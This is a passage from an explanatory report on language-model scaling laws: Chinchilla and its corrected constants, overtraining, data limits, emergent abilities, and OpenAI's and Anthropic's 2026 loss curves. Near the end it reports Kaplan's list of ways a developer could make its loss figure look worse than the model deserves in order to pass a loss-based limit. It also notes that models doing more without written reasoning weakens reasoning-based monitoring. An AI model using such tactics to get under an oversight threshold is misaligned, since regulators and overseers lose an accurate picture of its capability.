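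The paper also recommended how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. The best model size grew as compute^0.73 and the best amount of data only as compute^0.27, so a developer with 1,000 times more compute should have made the model about 155 times larger and used only 6.5 times as much text. Developers followed this advice with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), which were all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

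### Chinchilla

DeepMind's Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. First they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results:

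L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is never fully predictable. The second and third terms are the penalties for having a finite model and a finite amount of training text. *A* and *B* set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

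For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on about a fifth as much text, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. Its larger size reduced the loss very little, because most of its reducible loss (the part above *E*) came from the shortage of data.

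The best use of a budget follows from the same formula. Training compute *C* is about 6*ND*, so a larger model means fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two penalties then stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, and the reducible loss shrinks as

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154, and 10^(−0.154) is 0.70. Ten times more compute, spent optimally, therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left. The total loss falls by a much smaller fraction, for example from 1.94 to about 1.86 with ten times more compute.

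That is a fall of 4%, compared with 11% under Kaplan and colleagues' law. The difference is mostly due to *E*. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that loss must eventually level off, but their law has no floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all studies that leave out the floor get an exponent of about 0.05. Such a law can fit the data well and still predict too low a loss when extrapolated by several orders of magnitude.

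In all three of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, model size and data grew at about the same rate, close to the square root of compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter example above, on Gopher's compute budget, which was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets in their second method. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also took a quarter of the compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale, but the gap between the models was large enough that this limitation hardly mattered.

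### The corrected constants

The third method had an error that went unnoticed for two years. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of the dots in one of the original paper's charts, refitted the formula to them, and got different constants.

| | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
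| *A* and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.35 |
| *B* and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.37 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reducible part of that loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Share of reducible loss removed by 10× compute | 30% | 34% |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The published confidence intervals were far too narrow, which suggested an error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that the error occurred because a setting in their fitting program made it stop before it reached the best fit. Rounding the exponents for publication added to the error. At 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13%.

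The correction mattered little in practice, because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio given by the first two methods. It matters more for long-range forecasts. The original and corrected constants give predictions of Chinchilla's loss that differ by only 0.03, but the corrected constants leave about a third less room for improvement below that loss. They are also uncertain, with a standard error on *B* of 1,293, more than half the estimate itself.

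### Why Kaplan's advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run. That schedule was designed for about 130 billion tokens, so it made the shorter runs look worse than they should have.

This explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) recreated Kaplan and colleagues' setup and then corrected one problem at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The model-size exponent started at 0.84. (Kaplan and colleagues' figure was 0.88 before they adjusted it to 0.73 to account for batch size.) Counting the computation in the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup,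 the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. The old warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the ideal length of an entire run for some of the small models. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, the fix Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, only lowered it to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size, with no learning-rate decay, gave 0.50.

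Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how the original study counted parameters. That study left out the embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model but can be most of a tiny one. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song dropped the embeddings from Chinchilla's formula and simulated the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

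The two papers weigh the causes differently, but both trace the problem to the smallest models. Each run was fine. The mistakes were nearly invisible within the range of the experiments but became serious once developers extrapolated the results to models 100 times larger.

Chinchilla ended plans to keep making models larger without training them on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model the size of Megatron-Turing needed about 11 trillion training tokens, 40 times as many as Megatron-Turing received. A model with one trillion parameters would need 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 10 trillion would need 1.3 × 10²⁸, which is 26 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Lohn and Musser's stand-in for GPT-4 was a model 100 times the size of GPT-3. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly a thousand times the minimum they had calculated.

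### Training past the optimum

Few developers follow Chinchilla's ratio today. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ratios for several well-known models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 1 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
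| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

The reason is that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget, and developers also pay for inference. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) credits the researchers behind Meta's first Llama models with shifting attention to that second cost. If users generate *T* tokens over a model's lifetime, the total is about

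6ND + 2NT

A smaller *N* reduces both terms, but the model then needs more training tokens to reach the same loss.

With the corrected constants, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would need about 3.7 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take 30% more compute, but generating each token would take half as much. The smaller model would therefore use less compute overall after generating about 2.5 trillion tokens. Below about 11 billion parameters, the loss due to model size alone exceeds Chinchilla's entire reducible loss, so no amount of text would be enough to match Chinchilla without better data or methods.

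Because of overtraining, forecasters could no longer infer a model's training compute from its parameter count alone. A model with 8 billion parameters in 2024 could have taken more compute to train (7 × 10²³ FLOP) than GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP). Overtraining also made developers use up text much faster.

### Tests on runs outside the fit

The best-known test is from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted *L* = *aC^b* + *c*, a version of the law with compute as the only input, to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. In the published chart, GPT-4's loss is almost exactly on the fitted line. But OpenAI gave no numerical error, and outsiders can't know whether it would have published a failed prediction.

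Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has since run a stricter test. It fitted a scaling law to its smaller Delphi models and registered a forecast of the largest one's final loss before training it. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's release page for one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast, extrapolated from 300 times less compute, was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

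Most of the loss is irreducible and therefore nearly the same for every large model, so an error of 0.2% in the total is a larger error in the part that a forecast could get wrong. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a run of that size would have a loss of about 2.04, of which 0.22 is reducible. The error is about 2% of that reducible part, which is still very good for a 300-fold extrapolation.

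Scaling laws predict less accurately far outside the range of training runs they were fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on public collections of training runs. On one collection, Chinchilla's formula had about three times as much error far outside the fitted range as inside it. The paper's new formula roughly halved the error inside the range but was barely better far outside it (2.32, against 2.46 for Chinchilla's).

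All these tests hold the training method fixed. OpenAI and Marin each predicted their own next run, with their own data and recipe. A scaling law has no term for the date, so it can't forecast how fast a company's loss will fall from year to year, which is what the record OpenAI published in 2026 shows. To forecast that, one also needs to know how much the company will spend and how much its data and algorithms will improve.

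### Will the text run out?

Under Chinchilla's rule, the amount of text a model needs grows with the square root of compute. If all of Grok 4's training compute had gone to pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the run would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion.

In the 2022 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In the 2024 version, they estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. They moved the date back partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved better training material than they first assumed, and partly because developers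 can train on the same text more than once.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) measured the value of repeating training text, using about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes through the same text worked almost as well as new text. After that the benefit faded, and by the paper's fitted formula even unlimited repetition is worth no more than about 16 times the original text. Getting 820 trillion tokens from a stock of 300 trillion would take fewer than three passes. If the result holds for models hundreds of times larger, which nobody has shown publicly, a shortage of text would not by itself rule out the 2030 run.

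Overtraining brings forward the date when a training run would use 300 trillion tokens once. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run takes about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which training compute reaches around mid-2028 if it grows 4× a year from Grok 4. At 100 tokens per parameter, it takes only 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same trend reaches in early 2027.

As of late 2026, the first forecast looks too early, and it is too soon to judge the second. Nobody outside the leading labs knows how much of the stock of human-written text they have used. But OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the years before, so a shortage of text had not stopped progress at OpenAI. Developers can also generate text with other models or select data better so that models learn more from each token. Estimates of how much people have written don't account for either method.

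### Emergent abilities

Forecasters can't tell from a falling loss what a model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects examples of emergent abilities, which it defines as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed them. On addition and subtraction of small numbers, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP scored near zero, and scores rose abruptly above that point. On MMLU, several families of models did no better than guessing at 10²² FLOP but far better at 3 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

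Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p* then scores about *p*¹⁰:

| Probability of each token | Score on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
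| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 82% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic answers, most of the jump disappeared. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other counting only whether the model ranked the right option first. They also produced apparently emergent abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

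This explains the jumps well and makes it much less likely that something discontinuous happens inside the models, but it only partly solves the forecasting problem. A sum with one wrong digit in ten is useless to someone who needs the correct answer, so the harsh score is often the one that matters. It is also easier to find a smooth metric after a jump than to know beforehand what value of that metric a task will require. Wei and colleagues had themselves observed that the probability of correct answers was improving in models whose scores were still flat.

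### Predicting scores from loss or compute

OpenAI had some success forecasting GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes smoothly even when pass rates are tiny. But the method requires every smaller model in the fit to solve each problem at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the one group OpenAI charted and almost as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

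Leaving out the hardest problems is a serious limitation, because a safety team would most like to know in advance whether a model can solve them. OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when the outcome suggests the opposite.

Multiple-choice tests cause a different problem. A model gets credit when it gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. Lower loss usually means a higher probability for the right answer, but the probabilities of the wrong options also change, and average loss doesn't measure those changes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites 2025 work in which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty in forecasting frontier models' scores to these changes. The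 2026 paper also describes machine translation cases in which loss kept falling while the translations got worse.

Marin forecasts accuracy in two steps. It first uses compute to predict a quantity that changes smoothly, such as the log-probability of the correct option, and then converts this into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. The first step is useful because below about 10²¹ FLOP, the accuracy of Marin's own models stays near chance, leaving no trend to extrapolate, while the probabilities improve steadily. The second step is weaker because it assumes that the relationship between probability and accuracy is the same for the new model as for the models used to fit the curve.

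Some researchers predict accuracy directly from training compute, without predicting loss first. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Krajewski and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute when the experiments are well controlled. Most comparisons between companies don't meet that condition, because their models differ in data, design and, above all, post-training.

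## Did pretraining stall in 2024 and speed up in 2026?

Late in 2024, several well-placed people concluded that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. The Information reported in November that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some OpenAI researchers did not find it reliably better at coding. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival lab, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that "there is no wall". In a talk that December, Sutskever blamed a shortage of data, saying that compute keeps growing while the supply of internet data does not.

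None of them published loss figures, so outsiders had to judge from the next model whether pretraining had stalled. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. By OpenAI's launch figures, it answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. On AIME, a US math competition, it scored 36.7%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. Those are large gains, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier, scored 87.3% on AIME. GPT-4.5 also cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per output token. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer API within three months.

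GPT-4.5 looked like a failure mainly because reasoning models had already come out. It was a clear improvement over GPT-4o, the previous large model without reasoning training.

### What could have stalled

A scaling law fails if a model's loss is clearly higher than the law predicts for its compute. A company's pretraining can also stall because its larger runs go wrong, or because it gains more by using the compute for something else, but neither shows whether the law holds. People who said pretraining had hit a wall rarely specified which of the three they meant.

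There is some evidence that OpenAI both struggled to scale up pretraining and chose to prioritize post-training. gw treats the company's two years of failed scale-ups as common knowledge. Epoch AI says GPT-5's training run, in the same period, was small because post-training had become the better investment. Hardware may also have mattered, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of tokens, and a model as large as GPT-4.5 was slow and expensive to run on the servers OpenAI had in early 2025.

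### OpenAI's record

OpenAI published loss figures in November 2026. Pachocki's post charts the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text held out from OpenAI's codebase. The table below shows some of the values, as reported by overfeed.news in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

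| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | – |

These small differences in loss compound over a passage because each figure is an average over every token. A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, compared with 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 100 tokens of code, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the actual text about three million times as much probability as GPT-4 did.

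Loss was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz says the improvement began with GPT-5.3 and notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. So in April 2026 OpenAI had only returned to a level it first reached fourteen months earlier. Nearly all improvement beyond that level came in the seven months after April 2026.

Pretraining did stall for OpenAI's mainstream models, at least on this measure. But GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, and later models had much lower losses, so OpenAI had not reached the limit of what pretraining could do.

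It is harder to tell whether GPT-4.5 fell short of its scaling law, because OpenAI's law for this text is not public. The corrected Chinchilla constants allow a rough estimate. The internal model reached a loss of 0.732, so at least 0.178 of GPT-4's loss was reducible. Ten times more compute should have removed 34% of that reducible loss, or at least 0.06, and three times more should have removed at least 0.03. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. That is disappointing if compute rose tenfold, as OpenAI intended, but about right if it rose threefold, as Epoch AI estimates. Chinchilla's exponents also come from ordinary text rather than code, so this is only a weak test.

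### METR's two-segment fit

Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, fitted the two-segment line described earlier to OpenAI's figures. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the internal model, which would have made the second segment steeper, because it has no release date and including it would have mixed two ways of dating models.

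The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken almost seven years at the first rate and would take less than one at the second.

The factor of seven is much less certain than it looks. Techkoll reports that the METR researchers put the speedup at 4 to 10 times, depending on how they fit the trend. The earlier slope is also an average of two very different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly moved until 2026, so the ratio depends heavily on where the series starts.

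The result also depends on which models are included. A line fitted to all the releases counts OpenAI's return to smaller base models after GPT-4.5 as a lack of progress. If only models that set a new low are included, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 with GPT-4 to 0.876 with GPT-4.5, or about 0.018 a year, and then by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. That is still an acceleration, but less than fourfold, and three models are too few to show when the break happened.

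### Why scaling laws suggest a slowdown

When compute grows steadily, the diminishing returns in a scaling law become a yearly slowdown. Let *g* be the yearly growth factor of compute and *k* the exponent from the previous section, about 0.18 with the corrected constants. In one year, the reducible loss *L* − *E* then falls by

(*L* − *E*) × (1 − *g*^(−*k*))

With compute growing 5× a year, the second factor is about 0.25, so each year removes about a quarter of the remaining reducible loss. A fall of 0.04 one year would be followed by a fall of 0.03 the next. Cotra and Denain point out that a sevenfold speedup is far from what the law predicts for steady compute growth.

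The law also gives a sense of how much the growth rate would have had to change. For this purpose, better algorithms and data count as extra compute, and researchers call the combined total effective compute. If the reducible loss is about the same just before and just after the break, the speed at which loss falls is proportional to the logarithm of *g*. A 7.1-fold speedup then requires

*g* after = (*g* before)^7.1

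If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 5× a year before the break, it would have had to grow about 90,000× a year afterward, which is absurd. If it had been growing only 1.5× a year, 18× a year afterward would be enough. That is close to the industry-wide trend of about 15× a year, which combines 5× from larger training runs with about 3× from better algorithms. By this arithmetic, OpenAI's growth was unusually slow before 2026 and roughly normal afterward.

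### Catching up, or a faster pace?

The argument in *gw's Shortform* fits this well. It cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who around March 2026 described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is very close to METR's break. *gw* estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months. OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary research, and then scale up in a few overlapping steps on computing power it already had. *gw* does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

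This account has two weaknesses. It relies on an executive's description of their own company's product, and it treats OpenAI's earlier failures as established without any direct record of the runs. Still, it explains both the long flat stretch and the fall, which a theory about faster research in 2026 does not.

AI-assisted research could have contributed, since AI models were already writing much of the labs' code. But Pachocki says an avalanche of pretraining advances, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, and he doesn't give it as the cause of the 2026 figures. Most of the research behind a model trained in early 2026 also dates from 2024 and 2025, when AI systems could do less of it. Outsiders have little evidence for judging how much AI contributed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic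 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The explanations lead to very different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one half. From the internal model's 0.732, log-perplexity would reach that range in two and a half to four months on the fast trend, or in one and a half to two and a half years on the old one. If the speed-up is a catch-up, it should fade once OpenAI has used up its stored research and spare compute. The internal model's result shows only that it had not faded by November 2026.

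### Could the break be a measurement artifact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's chart might be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

A small test set is a problem mostly because it may not be representative. Random error matters less because every model predicts the same text. An unusually difficult file raises every model's loss, so much of the error cancels in comparisons between models. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a series of steadily falling scores.

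Changes in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, are harder to dismiss. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 270 and the tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens, so the loss per token is 0.90. If a new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits the same file into 270 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 1.00 per token. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) makes the same point about comparing developers, since vocabulary size alone can change the figure even when their models are equally capable.

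If OpenAI's chart does not correct for the larger vocabulary introduced with GPT-4o, it understates the improvement over GPT-4, and part of the flat stretch is an artifact. That vocabulary change came in 2024, so it cannot explain a fall that began in 2026. A tokenizer change could explain the fall only if it came later and was not disclosed. Reporting loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

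The most serious concern is that all the test text is code. A developer can improve a model's predictions of code by training it on more code, without improving it equally at everything else. Raschka gives the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work behind pretraining gains. Newer training data may also contain more code that resembles OpenAI's in its tools or style. In either case, the drop in loss on OpenAI's codebase would be real, but a forecaster who took it as a measure of general ability would overestimate the progress. Results on several other kinds of text would show whether the improvement is general, but OpenAI has not published any.

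### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's own record. These values from it are the ones 机器之心 reports:

| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
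| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.225 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Anthropic's lower figures are therefore not evidence that its models are better. The slopes are easier to compare as percentages, which do not depend on whether a company averages over tokens or characters.

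Anthropic's loss fell by about 7% a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and then by about 17% a year up to the November internal model. In METR's fit for OpenAI, the rate is roughly 2% a year before the break and 19% after it. So the two companies improved at similar rates in 2026, and the main difference is that OpenAI had been slower before, as one would expect if it was catching up. However, the irreducible part of the loss may differ between the two test sets. Techkoll reports that METR reached a similar view in an update to its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and METR attributes part of the contrast to OpenAI's flat earlier record.

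The evidence that Anthropic sped up comes from very few models. Its released models barely improved between April and August 2026. The 17% rate is also calculated from a released model and an internal one, which makes progress look faster because companies finish models some time before releasing them. Comparing only the three internal models on the chart avoids that problem. Their loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November, or about 20% a year, but this covers only three months.

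Larger runs are probably not the main reason for Anthropic's gains. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. That threshold is under five times the estimate for GPT-4 and about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kaplan attributes this to fast algorithmic progress, which he says has made total training compute a much worse guide to a model's capabilities than its loss is. OpenAI hasn't disclosed anything comparable, so scale could still explain much of its fall.

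### Why capability scores did not jump

The capability indices did not start rising faster in 2026, although they should have if lower loss means a more intelligent model. In the table of OpenAI's models above, AECI rose by 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, while loss fell by 0.002. It then rose by 27 points in the nineteen months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while loss fell by 0.141.

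On December 5, 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores even when loss has barely changed. It also raises scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index, because both let models write as much as is useful. The balance between the two kinds of progress has shifted at OpenAI. On this view, better use of tokens accounts for most of the gains in 2024 and 2025, and better prediction accounts for a larger share in 2026, while the total grows at a fairly steady rate.

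METR labels the note as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports and does not necessarily represent the organization's position. The note's main difficulty is that the gains from using tokens must slow at about the time loss starts to fall. That would be quite a coincidence if the two were independent, but they may be linked, because a company that moves staff and compute into pretraining has less of both for reinforcement learning.

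If the hypothesis is right, a benchmark that strictly limits how much models can write should show little acceleration in 2024 and clear acceleration in 2026. WeirdML V2 provides a little evidence for the first part. Epoch AI found no acceleration on this coding benchmark, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. The result was tentative, though, and the data ended before the 2026 fall in loss.

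Time lags may also explain some of the mismatch. Most of OpenAI's fall in loss came after April 2026, so only a few months of models could reflect it in the indices. But a lag would not explain the break that nostalgebraist found in OpenAI's ECI scores in 2024, when loss hardly changed.

### Loss as a measure of progress

Pachocki wants to use loss because it reflects a broad range of abilities in one number and does not reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it may give early warning of abilities nobody has thought to test yet.

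When post-training is similar, lower loss does go with higher capability. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on AECI. Loss also measures how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which capability scores can obscure. Writing out reasoning does not lower perplexity, and OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without written reasoning. That matters for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning.

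But loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Anthropic's three Sonnet models from 2024 and early 2025 had the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

Forecasters also can't tell from a loss figure which abilities to expect. Pachocki's post links a loss of about 0.76 to groundbreaking results in mathematics, but that link was made after the fact. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki also has expectations for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The trend in loss gives a date for reaching that range, but no scaling law specifies what a model will be able to do there.

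Loss could also become less reliable if regulators or companies set limits on it. 机器之心 reports several ways Kaplan says a developer could make its figure look worse without weakening the finished model. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, train partly on a different objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from the training data. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Making a model look worse on a capability index is harder, because the developer would have to release a worse product or misreport its scores. Kaplan also expects a limit on loss alone to push companies toward smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. The published series would then flatten even if capabilities kept growing, much as OpenAI's did between 2023 and 2025.

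## How much progress comes from better algorithms and data?

A developer can lower a model's loss without using more compute by improving the network design, training method or training text. Researchers express the improvement as a compute multiplier, the factor by which the old method's compute would need to grow to match the new one. A method that reaches a given score with half the compute has a multiplier of two.

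Suppose the compute needed for a fixed score halves every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a developer could reach that score with an eighth of the compute. Alternatively, the developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model as good as one that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier. This is an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8×, per year.

Most papers call this algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the broader name because better data counts too.

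### The standard estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older test text. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and let both penalties shrink over time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here *t* is the publication date in years, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which better methods reduce the two penalties. A better method therefore has the same effect as a larger model or more text. Effective model size grows at a rate of *a*/α and effective data at *b*/β. Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every

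ln 2 ÷ (a/α + b/β) years

After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with a range from 1.8× to 6.3×. Over five years, the low end would multiply the effective compute from a fixed budget by about 18 and the high end by about 10,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, from a 2024 study.

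Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain that large in their data. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

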